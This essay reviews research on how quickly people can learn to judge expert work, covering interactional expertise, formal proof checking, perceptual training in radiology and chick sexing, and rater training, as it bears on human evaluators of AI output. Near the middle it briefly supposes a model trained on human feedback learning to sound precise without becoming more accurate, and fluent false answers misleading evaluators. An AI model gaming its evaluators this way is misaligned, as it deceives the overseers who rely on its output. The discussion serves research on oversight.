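Kruger and Dunning recognised that some people can judge work that they can't do. Basketball coaches may understand strategy very well without being able to dunk, and art appraisers can evaluate fine calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. These judges have the knowledge and lack only a physical skill. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans go much further and apply the idea to physics. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the way its practitioners talk about it. They argue that someone can acquire interactional expertise through conversation alone, and that their understanding can then be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements.

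Researchers test fluency in a field's language with an imitation game. A judge from the field questions a practitioner and someone who has only learned the language, without knowing which is which, and tries to tell them apart from their answers. In the best-known experiment, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. The researchers attribute this to colour-blind people spending their whole lives among people who talk about colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could identify people who lacked such long exposure to a group's language.

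Collins took the test himself after spending nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves. Nine other physicists read his answers to seven questions alongside those of a real physicist. Seven of the physicists could not tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist. But the organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The test also did not measure whether Collins could find an error in a physics paper, which is a different skill from talking like a physicist.

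Collins came closer to real judging in 2000, when he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO. Barish reasoned that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, so the extra length of the 4-kilometre detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. The large detectors would also need power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector, and Collins asked whether the prototype had used it. It had not. Barish agreed that this could introduce new noise, but regarded it as a matter of hard work rather than a fundamental problem.

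Collins had noticed a gap in a leading physicist's argument without being able to build a detector. But he was drawing on the objections of a LIGO scientist who disagreed with Barish. When he later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another dispute with the physicists, and he and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided. They also warn that a clear explanation of science can make people feel they understand it when they don't. This is a particular danger for evaluators who rely on an AI system's explanations of its own work.

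So people can learn to judge some expert work without learning to do it, but this example gives no reason to think they can learn quickly. Nearly a decade is close to the ten years that Ericsson and colleagues thought people needed to reach international level in a field. Successful coaches can take just as long. Arrigo Sacchi, who never played professional football, coached smaller teams for well over a decade before he won the European Cup with AC Milan in 1989 and 1990. Coaches like Sacchi are also a biased sample, because few people hear of the non-players who judged football poorly.

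### When software checks the proof

Software can do almost all the work of checking a mathematical proof for the judge if the proof is written in a suitable form. Several of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 came in such a form. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if even one step fails. The judge doesn't have to look for a hidden flaw in a long argument, or even follow it.

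Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. One way to write this is that for every number n there is a prime p, greater than n, for which p + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out "greater than n", the theorem becomes trivial, and the software will accept a valid proof that uses p = 3 for every n.

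Other mistakes are harder to see. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. The judge should also check whether the proof relies on extra axioms, although Lean can list these.

A statement may be a few lines long while its proof runs to thousands, so the statement takes far less time to read. How much training a person needs to judge it depends on the definitions it uses. Many students could learn in an afternoon to spot the missing words in the twin prime example. But if a theorem is about objects that take a graduate course to define, the judge needs most of that course. The software also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting. Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming,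 there is usually no formal statement to check; nobody knows, for example, how to write "this contract protects the client" in Lean.

### What makes work cheap to judge

People can learn to judge work quickly when they have a short check to apply. For example, a legal assistant needs little legal knowledge to look up whether a case cited in a brief exists. But judging whether the case supports the argument may require years of legal training.

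When the outcome of work is visible, people can judge it with almost no domain skill. Leike notes that football spectators can see who is winning from the scoreboard, and that people can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Sport is a favourable example, though, because people design games so that spectators can follow them. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what a pill contains, and Leike says the market is often full of low-quality products. Outcomes can also come too late to act on, as when a client has to wait 20 years to see whether a pension plan was sound.

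Work is also easier to judge if it consists of separate parts. If an AI system has classified 5,000 invoices, an evaluator can check a random 50, and 5 errors among them would suggest an error rate of around 10%. Several people can share the checking, and each has to learn only one kind of check. Checking parts separately fails when they depend on one another, for example when a definition on the first page of a contract changes the meaning of a clause on the thirtieth.

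How hard a piece of work is to judge depends on what is being checked. A trainee could find many of the false sentences in an AI-written summary of a patient's notes by comparing each sentence with the notes. Finding what the summary has left out is harder, because it requires reading all the notes and knowing which details matter.

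## How fast can people learn to recognise good and bad cases from examples?

People can learn to recognise a category from many examples, often without being able to state the rule. This is called perceptual learning, and it is how most people learned to tell a man's face from a woman's at a glance. A radiologist who sees at once that a scan looks wrong is partly using the same kind of skill, usually developed over years of ordinary work. Psychologists have tried to teach such skills in hours. If bad AI output also has a recognisable look, employers might be able to train evaluators very quickly.

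In this training, a computer shows the trainee a case, such as an X-ray, and the trainee decides which category it belongs to. The computer immediately gives the right answer, often with an arrow to the relevant spot, and shows the next case. Like deliberate practice, this has a clear goal and immediate feedback, but each attempt takes only seconds. In a hospital, the same cases would arrive much more slowly, and the trainee might never learn which judgements were wrong.

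The program can also adapt to the trainee. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023), 20 students sorted images of skin tissue into normal tissue and four kinds of disease. The program dropped a category once the student had identified it correctly and quickly three times in a row, so the student spent the remaining practice on the categories they still confused. Afterwards, the students could tell normal from abnormal tissue better than chance when they saw an image for only half a second. The paper also describes an earlier study in which roughly 17 minutes of similar training raised medical students' accuracy by about 13%.

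Trainees can learn to tell good cases from bad without understanding what they are looking at. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to peck one button for benign breast tissue and another for malignant tissue, rewarding correct answers with food. The birds' accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 85% in 15 days. They were right 85% of the time on slides they had never seen, compared with 87% on familiar ones.

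The pigeons failed to learn to classify breast masses in mammograms, which radiologists also find hard. After 80 days of training, the best two birds were right about 80% of the time on the training images. But the group scored only 50% on new images on the first day and 44% over the next four, because the birds had memorised the training images. Anyone who tests human trainees only on the cases they practised with can also mistake memory for skill.

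### Sexing chicks

Egg producers need to separate male chicks from females early, but visible differences such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month, so hatcheries employ people to sort chicks soon after they hatch. The sexer opens the chick's vent with thumbs and forefinger and looks for about half a second at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get over 98% right. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) examined why the job had a reputation for taking years to learn.

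Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 photographs of chick genitals on and off for almost twenty years without working out how the sexes differed. The researchers asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each photograph that indicated the chick's sex. They then saw that the male's genital bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or concave. They wrote an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. It explained where to look and described the male bead as round like a ball or a watermelon, and the female one as flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

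The researchers then tested 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks. Each person sorted the 18 photographs twice, in different orders, without being told which answers were right. One group read the sheet between the two attempts. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, also sorted the photographs.

| Photographs sorted correctly | First attempt | Second attempt |
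|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

After reading the sheet, novices also tended to misjudge the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that both were using the shape of the bead.

These results don't show that a minute's reading is enough to make someone a chick sexer. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and the professionals never misclassified the most common types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the photographs by how often each type occurs, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the trained novices' to 89.8%. Both are still far below what professionals achieve with live birds. The test took away much of the professionals' advantage, because they had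 never seen photographs of chick genitals before and couldn't vary the pressure on the bead to see its shape more clearly, as they can with a live chick. It also left out handling the bird, which the novices had not learned.

The researchers also worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it may fit those better than it would fit new ones. The sexers' own descriptions did match it, though.

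The professionals estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months on the job to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their peak, which averaged 99.4%. Much of the later learning was about rare types in which the usual difference between the sexes is hard to see. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correctly sexed bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer with 95% accuracy would have lost $8 on every thousand birds. A sexer needed about 97.2% accuracy to break even, and at 99.4% would have earned $7.84 per thousand.

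The novices were given a rule and no feedback, so they did not learn from examples. The experiment shows how much time trainees can save when someone puts an expert's cue into words. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram in their training, so they might have learned faster with one. But somebody has to find the rule first, and finding this one took an expert with 50 years' experience and two psychologists who knew what kind of difference to look for.

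### Hip fractures in 52 minutes?

The best-known evidence for learning from examples alone comes from *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017). In six experiments, 142 novices, mostly students at the University of Melbourne, decided whether X-rays of a hip showed a fracture. Half of the X-rays did, and surgeons had confirmed every fracture. After a mistake, the image reappeared with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one. Nobody explained any rules. Before training, the novices were right 55.9% of the time.

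Different groups then trained on 200 to 1,280 images and took a test on new ones. The researchers gave the same kind of test to five qualified radiologists and five residents (doctors training in radiology) with an average of 1.2 years' experience. They reported that the "more able students" became as accurate as the radiologists in less than an hour.

That claim is about the top five people in each group of about 23. To keep luck from inflating the result, the researchers picked the top five by their scores on the first half of the test and used only their scores on the second half. They then fitted a straight line to the results of the groups that had trained on 640 and 1,280 images, and estimated that the top five would match the residents after 1,037 images and the radiologists after 1,121. At an average of 2.77 seconds per image, 1,121 images would take 52 minutes, which seems to leave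 out the time spent looking at corrections. The group that trained on 1,280 images did so over two days.

The average novice never reached the residents' level, even after 1,280 images. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that novices averaged about 90% after two days, compared with 94% for the experts. That is impressive for so little training, but it means about ten mistakes in every hundred images instead of six. Chen and colleagues doubted that more practice would have closed the gap, because residents also learn explicit rules. After about an hour's practice, roughly the best fifth of students can probably match radiologists at recognising one kind of fracture in a cropped X-ray.

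The study also tested how to choose the examples. Chen and colleagues compare perceptual learning to training an artificial neural network, and expected people to learn faster from difficult examples, as such networks often do. But novices who saw 62 difficult images four times each did worse than novices who saw 200 images chosen at random. The researchers concluded that training cases should resemble the ones people will meet, though the group shown difficult images also saw fewer different ones. Repetition in itself did no harm, since 320 images shown twice worked as well as 640 different ones. The result for difficult images complicates Biederman and Shiffrar's suggestion that chick sexers could master rare types faster from an album of them. An album would probably work best alongside plenty of ordinary cases.

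### Harder images, new images and forgetting

Hip fractures may be a favourable case, since untrained people already do slightly better than chance. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020) studied a task at which novices start with no ability. Sixty people trained for four days on pairs of chest X-rays, picking the one with a tumour and then pointing to the tumour. Their average d′ on new images rose from about 0 to between 0.7 and 1.0, depending on the experiment. That is still well below the 1.6 of Evaluator B, who caught six in ten wrong answers.

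The novices also learned nothing that helped them with the least visible tumours. They reported cancer in 41% of new X-rays with such a tumour and in 41% of healthy ones. Some of what they did learn worked only on the X-rays they had trained on. When the researchers cut the tumours out of those X-rays, the novices could still often tell which came from cancer patients, apparently from incidental details such as a slightly darker rib cage.

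Marris and colleagues asked for a finer judgement, grading fat in the liver from 1 to 7 on ultrasound images. Ninety people practised on 400 images over four sessions, which took about an hour altogether. Their average error fell by about 0.7 of a grade, mostly because of the first session, and stayed about 0.45 of a grade larger than the experts'. (There was no objective measure to use as a reference standard, so the researchers used the average grade from five experts.)

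The researchers then tried something like the chick-sexing sheet. The experts named three features they looked at, such as the brightness of the lines around the blood vessels, and the researchers marked these on the training images with arrows, circles and short descriptions, but this didn't help. Further questioning showed that the experts were reasoning about how each image had been made. An expert might notice from the blood vessels that the operator had set the machine's gain (signal amplification) too high, and then interpret the rest of the image differently. The same feature could therefore mean different things in different images, and a novice who knew only the three features couldn't allow for that.

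In another version of the experiment, people practised on pairs of livers, deciding which one had a given grade. They got good at this, but their grading of single livers improved only about half as much as that of people who had practised grading. The group that practised on pairs had seen fewer views of each liver, which may partly explain the difference. Still, an evaluator who has learned to rank AI answers may not have learned to tell whether a particular answer is good enough.

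Few of these experiments tested whether people remember what they learn. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) tested this with 15 people, who saw nearly 6,500 mammograms over nine sessions, often for only about half a second each. Average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, then fell back to 0.26 after 7 to 10 days without practice. Even the initial rise was statistically significant only among the nine people who had improved during the training. The training had a clearer effect on people's thresholds. They became more willing to call any mammogram abnormal, and they still were a week later.

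This was an exceptionally hard task, because many of the abnormal mammograms contained no visible lesion and the feedback never showed where to look. People may better remember how to recognise fractures, but Chen and colleagues tested their novices only right after training.

### When experience produces good intuition

Whether practice with examples produces real skill depends partly on the field. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of his judgements, even though statistics from the training school showed they were almost worthless. Despite these different experiences, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition.

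To learn to recognise good and bad cases, people must have cues that reliably indicate which is which, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns have both. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers later identified the cues, some of which were new to the medical literature, and used them to train other nurses. Stock pickers are much worse placed, because if a public cue reliably predicted a price rise, investors would already have bought the stock and driven up the price.

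Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An evaluator of AI output could have a milder version of this problem. If the supervisor who corrects their judgments is impressed by fluent writing, the evaluator will learn to reward fluency and will feel more and more expert.

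Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good the information is. A false but coherent answer from an AI system may therefore make an evaluator very confident.

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier compared fields in which experienced professionals do and don't perform well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of task. Kahneman and Klein summarise the lists:

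| Evidence of real expertise | Poor performance despite experience | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, grain inspectors, chess masters, mathematicians, physicists, accountants, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Physicians, nurses, auditors |

Predictable outcomes, good feedback and things that stay still while the expert examines them are all more common in the first column. The third column shows that expertise can be uneven even within one job. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

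These conditions determine whether skill can develop, not how quickly. Livestock judges, for example, still need years of experience. The conditions also apply only to skills that rely on intuition, and checking a factorization by multiplying doesn't require intuition.

### Could evaluators learn to recognise bad AI output this way?

Some evaluation of AI output resembles sorting X-rays. A moderator who decides whether chatbot replies break a content rule may see hundreds of short cases a day, and if senior staff have already agreed on the right answers, a program can give feedback after each one. Perceptual training would be worth trying there, but it looks much less promising for judging a legal memo or a mathematical proof.

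One reason is that the skills in these experiments are narrow. Radiologists look for many things besides hip fractures. Chen and colleagues left out X-rays with metal implants or diseased bone, so the novices never had to notice that something else was wrong or decide what an abnormality meant for the patient. In principle, someone could train on one abnormality after another, and learning 300 of them at an hour each would still take far less time than a residency. But none of these experiments tested whether people can combine such skills and look for everything at once, and Chen and colleagues expected only partial transfer even to fractures of other bones.

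Training speed also depends on how long each case takes to judge. The graders in *GDPval* needed a little over an hour for each comparison. At that rate, 1,121 cases would take more than six months of full-time work instead of 52 minutes. People might need fewer cases if they learn more from each long one, especially with detailed feedback. But errors are rarer in good AI output than fractures were in the training set. If one answer in ten is wrong, a trainee has to read five times as many answers to see the same number of errors than if half were wrong. In all of the yes-or-no medical tests, at least half the images were abnormal, so the results don't show how well trainees would do when most cases are fine.

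A deeper problem is that errors in long arguments don't have a consistent appearance. Suppose a line in a proof divides both sides of an equation by x − 3. This step is valid only if the proof has already established that x is not 3. The line looks the same either way, so nobody could learn to recognise the mistake from such lines alone, however many they studied. The evaluator has to know that dividing by zero is not allowed and check whether the earlier steps rule it out, much as the liver experts had to work out how an image was made before they could interpret it. Similarly, an invented court case can have a name as plausible as a real one's.

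Pooling the judgements of several quickly trained people would help correct some of their mistakes. Levenson and colleagues added up the votes of four pigeons on breast-tissue images the birds had trained on. A randomly chosen malignant image had about a 99% chance of getting more "cancer" votes than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. The equivalent figures for the individual birds were between 73% and 85%. But pooling helps only if the voters make different mistakes. All five professional chick sexers misclassified the same female chick, whose bead looked convex in the photograph, so a vote would not have corrected the error. Voting would also fail if the evaluators had all learned to associate polish with quality.

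The cues in AI work may also change, whereas chick sexers could spend years learning rare types because the birds stayed the same. An evaluator might learn that one model gives vague answers when it lacks the relevant information, and use this to find errors. If the developer's next model makes up precise details instead, the evaluator may trust it most when it is wrong. Training on human feedback could even remove useful cues. If evaluators consistently reject vague answers, the model may learn to sound precise without becoming more accurate.

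## What does rater training improve?

When pieces of work are too long or too varied for evaluators to learn from hundreds of quick examples, an employer can teach them the standard to apply. Psychologists call this rater training and have mostly studied it in managers who score their employees' performance. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, traces the research to a 1948 report on American army officers, who did a better job of rating their soldiers after some training on the headings of the evaluation form.

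The best-supported method is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. It teaches a shared standard through definitions, practice ratings and feedback, so that a 5 from one evaluator means the same as a 5 from another.

### A 90-minute session

*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) describes a typical training session. The trainees were students who would watch videos of managers talking to a problem employee and rate each manager from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, such as building rapport and resolving conflict.

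The trainer began with a lecture on the dimensions of a job and the need to watch people's behaviour with these in mind. The trainer then handed out the rating scales, discussed what each dimension meant, gave examples of behaviour at different levels, and explained what sort of manager should get a 7, a 5 or a 2. Next, the students watched a practice video, rated the manager and discussed their ratings. The trainer then told them the correct score on each dimension, which experts had set after studying the video's script. The group did the same with a second video. The session took about an hour and a half, and later versions have taken as little as 45 minutes.

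Afterwards, the students rated six managers they had not seen before. Their ratings differed from the experts' by 0.89 points on average, compared with 1.36 for students who had spent the 90 minutes on an unrelated role-play. The trained students also agreed with one another more closely (a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.50). The training improved accuracy on four of the five dimensions but made no significant difference on building rapport.

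Half of the 144 students in the experiment used a different form, on which they counted how often each manager did particular things. For this form, Pulakos designed another 90-minute course. The students memorised the list of behaviours, then practised keeping a mental tally while they watched the two videos. Pulakos tried both courses with both forms:

| Average distance from the experts | Taught the standards | Taught to count behaviours | No training |
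|---|---|---|---|
| Rating managers from 1 to 7 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Counting behaviours (0 to 3 or more) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Among the students who had to count, learning how to count halved the error, but learning the standards had no effect. An evaluator who has learned how many marks to deduct for each kind of mistake may therefore be no better at noticing the mistakes. The students who had learned to count also gave somewhat better ratings, perhaps because they remembered more of what each manager had done.

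### Why avoiding rating errors does not make ratings accurate

Before frame-of-reference training was introduced, courses usually warned people about common rating errors, such as leniency and halo. Leniency is scoring everyone too high. Halo is letting a general impression of someone affect every score, so that a likeable manager gets high marks even for planning. Latham, Wexley and Pursell, in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, gave such training to managers in a large company and tested them six months later on videos of job candidates. Pulakos counts theirs among the courses that reduced rating errors.

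But people who make fewer of these errors are not necessarily more accurate. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) found that training reduced halo among 123 students without improving their accuracy. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 students to error training, training in the standards, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Training in the standards improved accuracy and reduced leniency. Students who took both courses were less accurate than those trained only in the standards, so the error training seems to have done harm.

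The psychologist Lee Cronbach's analysis of accuracy, from 1955, helps to explain this. Suppose that, according to experts, Ann deserves 6 for rapport and 6 for resolving conflict, and Bob deserves 3 for each. Here are four evaluators whose ratings are all exactly one point off:

| Evaluator | Ann: rapport, conflict | Bob: rapport, conflict | Cronbach's name for what is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 7, 7 | 4, 4 | Elevation |
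| X | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | Differential elevation |
| Y | 7, 5 | 4, 2 | Stereotype accuracy |
| Z | 7, 5 | 2, 4 | Differential accuracy |

W is too generous to everyone. X sees too small a difference between Ann and Bob. Y thinks people in general are better at rapport than at resolving conflict. Z gets the two managers' individual strengths wrong, thinking Ann is better at rapport and Bob at resolving conflict.

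Real evaluators make a mixture of these mistakes, and Cronbach's method separates them. Let e be the error in a rating, meaning the evaluator's score minus the experts' score for person i on dimension j. It has four parts:

eᵢⱼ = ē + (ēᵢ − ē) + (ēⱼ − ē) + (eᵢⱼ − ēᵢ − ēⱼ + ē)

Here ē is the evaluator's average error over all ratings, ēᵢ is the average error for that person, and ēⱼ is the average error on that dimension. The four parts correspond to the four rows of the table. If you square each part and average it over all the ratings, the results add up to the average squared error:

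average of e² = E² + DE² + SA² + DA²

Each of the four evaluators above has an average squared error of 1, all of it in one component.

The usual measures of halo and leniency don't use the experts' scores. They count an evaluator as showing halo if each person's scores are too similar across dimensions, and as lenient if the scores are too high overall. But Ann is equally good at both things, so an evaluator who correctly gives her two 6s seems to show halo. If that evaluator takes a course on avoiding halo and starts spreading out the scores, the result may be Z's ratings, which show less halo but are also less accurate. Pulakos similarly explains that people learn a new habit of filling in the form, while the high or similar scores they are trying to avoid may be correct. Warnings about leniency could likewise lead an evaluator to mark down good AI output when most of the batch deserves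 high marks.

How much each component matters depends on the judging task. W would wrongly pass Bob if the pass mark were 4, but would correctly rank Ann above him. Y would also rank them correctly, because Y makes the same mistake with everyone. An evaluator who reports a model's strengths and weaknesses to an AI developer needs to avoid Z's mistake.

### How large are the gains?

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the early experiments in a meta-analysis. According to Gorman, it found that frame-of-reference training improved ratings by an average d of 0.83, where d is the difference between the averages of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation. (This d is related to the d′ used for sorting right answers from wrong ones, but it compares two groups of people.) If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of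 0.83 means the average trained person is more accurate than about 80% of untrained people.

The average trained person can still be inaccurate even when training has a large effect. In Pulakos's 1984 experiment, the effect was very large (d was about 2), but the trained students' ratings still differed from the experts' by almost a point on a seven-point scale. d was so large partly because students in the same group were similarly accurate, which made the standard deviation small.

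*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that the training works. The size of the improvement depended on how researchers measured accuracy. It was among the largest for behavioural accuracy, meaning how well people observe and remember what someone did, and for Borman's measure. Borman's measure correlates an evaluator's ratings of different people with the experts' ratings, one dimension at a time. Like any correlation, it doesn't show whether the evaluator is too harsh or too generous overall.

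In four experiments, 471 American students took either a 45-minute frame-of-reference session or a session with a general video about assessing performance, then rated a weak executive and a stronger one. The difference between the two executives accounted for 54.6% of the variation in ratings among students who had the frame-of-reference training, compared with 33.5% among the others. Disagreement about how far apart the executives were accounted for 13% of the variation in the trained group and 22.8% in the other.

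Both groups gave the stronger executive similar ratings, but the untrained students were more generous to the weaker one. If the same is true of AI output, untrained evaluators will mainly err by accepting poor work. However, the students saw only two executives, who also differed in age, looks and manner. The percentages measure how sharply students distinguished the two, which isn't quite accuracy, because a student who exaggerated the difference would also score well.

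### Practice, feedback or explanation?

In most of these experiments, the untrained group did no practice ratings, so the trained group's advantage could have come from the explanation of the standard, the practice or the feedback. *Rater training*, an experiment published in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested these separately and used a stricter control group. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the benefit. The explanation made people agree with one another more closely but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

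An employer who checked only inter-rater reliability would have wrongly concluded that the explanation made people better judges. Feedback works better because it shows each trainee how far off their score was on a particular case. Definitions are probably still necessary when trainees don't know what a dimension means, but a short course should spend most of its time on practice cases with known scores.

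Making a training course longer may not help much. *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), a meta-analysis of courses that teach people to judge others, found that the training approach mattered more than the length. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues found that training assessors had a stronger effect on the accuracy of their ratings of job candidates' presentations than the assessors' background or the size of the team. Most people can follow a presentation, though, so background may matter more for technical work.

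### Training people who already know the field

Medical schools have also trained the doctors who examine students' clinical skills. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of this training, most of which used frame-of-reference methods to align examiners' scoring. Some studies found modest improvements in accuracy or reliability, while others found almost no change or only stricter marking.

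In a 1980 study, 18 examiners marked videos of neurological examinations, and some then received up to two and a half hours of training. Two months later they marked the same videos again, and the training had not significantly improved their agreement. In a 2008 study, untrained examiners gave higher marks than trained ones. The benefits of training were clearest for borderline students, whose results are most likely to change if the examiner makes a small mistake.

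*The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments* (Maniar) randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they rated trainees' suturing and knot-tying. It found no significant effect from the training.

Doctors may have less to gain from training because they can already tell good clinical work from bad, or they may be reluctant to give up their own standards. Thampy and colleagues note that, in research on how examiners rate doctors at work, experienced examiners sometimes respond less to training, especially when the official standard conflicts with their own idea of competence. Newcomers have no such idea to give up, so they might learn a marking scheme more readily than experts, as long as they can understand what it refers to.

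### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Rating a manager from 1 to 7 is close to applying a marking scheme, while peer review, in which researchers judge a paper before a journal publishes it, is closer to looking for errors that no one has pointed out. In a randomised trial of 609 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps with peer review (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004).

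The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about clinical trials. All the reviewers judged one paper before training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, with exercises, and the third group got no training. The reviewers judged a second paper two to three months later, and a third paper about six months after that.

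| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in paper 2, out of 9 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in paper 3, out of 9 | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting paper 2 | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, reviewers who had studied at home found about one more major error than untrained reviewers. The confidence interval for that difference implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 errors, so d was roughly 0.65. Relative to the differences between individuals, the trained reviewers improved almost as much as the people in Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis. But they still missed about six of the nine errors. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper, so the count may understate what they could have found.

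Training may still have helped reviewers find about half an error more on the third paper, although the gain is often said to have disappeared. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors than on the second paper, but the gap narrowed because the untrained group improved by more. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's first score and for the number of comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, apparently by combining the two trained groups on the third paper. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90, but Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate.

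Trained reviewers were also more willing to reject papers. In the home-study group, 91% recommended rejecting the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation, because all three papers were very poor. The trained reviewers also found more of the planted errors, so they hadn't simply become stricter. But the trial included no good papers, so it can't show whether they would have rejected more of those too. The researchers also did not count how often reviewers criticised something that was correct.

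Reviewers also found some kinds of error much more easily than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that biased randomisation was the error reviewers found most often in all three papers. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found it. Reviewers were worse at noticing problems with the context of the study. Courses on appraising clinical trials routinely cover flawed randomisation, whereas spotting a problem with context may require knowing what other researchers have already done.

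The later trials give little more support for training. Of the ten trials in Cochrane's review, only the *BMJ* trial measured how many errors reviewers found. The others mostly measured whether editors thought the reviews were better, and training had little or no effect on that. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) tested a longer programme, in which new reviewers discussed each of their first three reviews with an experienced reviewer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) included this trial in a meta-analysis and found no overall improvement from training.

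They did find that papers improved by an average of 0.58 standard deviations when the journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers, although this figure comes from only two trials with about a hundred papers in total. Similarly, Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. Both results suggest that the reviewers lacked domain skill, which a one-day course can't teach.

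### What the trainees already understood

The trials of peer reviewers seem to contradict the research on rating managers because the trainees started with different knowledge and had different things to learn. The students who rated managers had dealt with other people all their lives. They could recognise rudeness or a clumsy attempt to settle an argument, and 83 of the 144 in Pulakos's 1984 experiment said they had some experience of performance appraisal. They lacked the experts' scale, but the experts had already decided which behaviour mattered and how much, so it is not surprising that the students could learn it in 90 minutes.

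The peer reviewers had no such list for the paper they were reviewing. They had to work out what the researchers should have done and notice where the paper departed from it. Most of the laboratory experiments also tested people immediately after training, while the reviewers had to remember theirs for months. The reviewers were experienced researchers, and a newcomer with no background in clinical trials would probably have found fewer errors after the same training.

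Frame-of-reference training therefore suits some evaluations of AI output. For example, a company might want people to score a chatbot's replies to customers for politeness, clarity and whether they answer the question. Most adults already understand all three, so an hour or two of practice on replies with agreed scores could be enough for them to score consistently. Experts would still have to write the definitions and score the practice cases, and if they undervalue something, the trainees will learn to undervalue it too. Examination boards use a similar procedure to standardise their markers.

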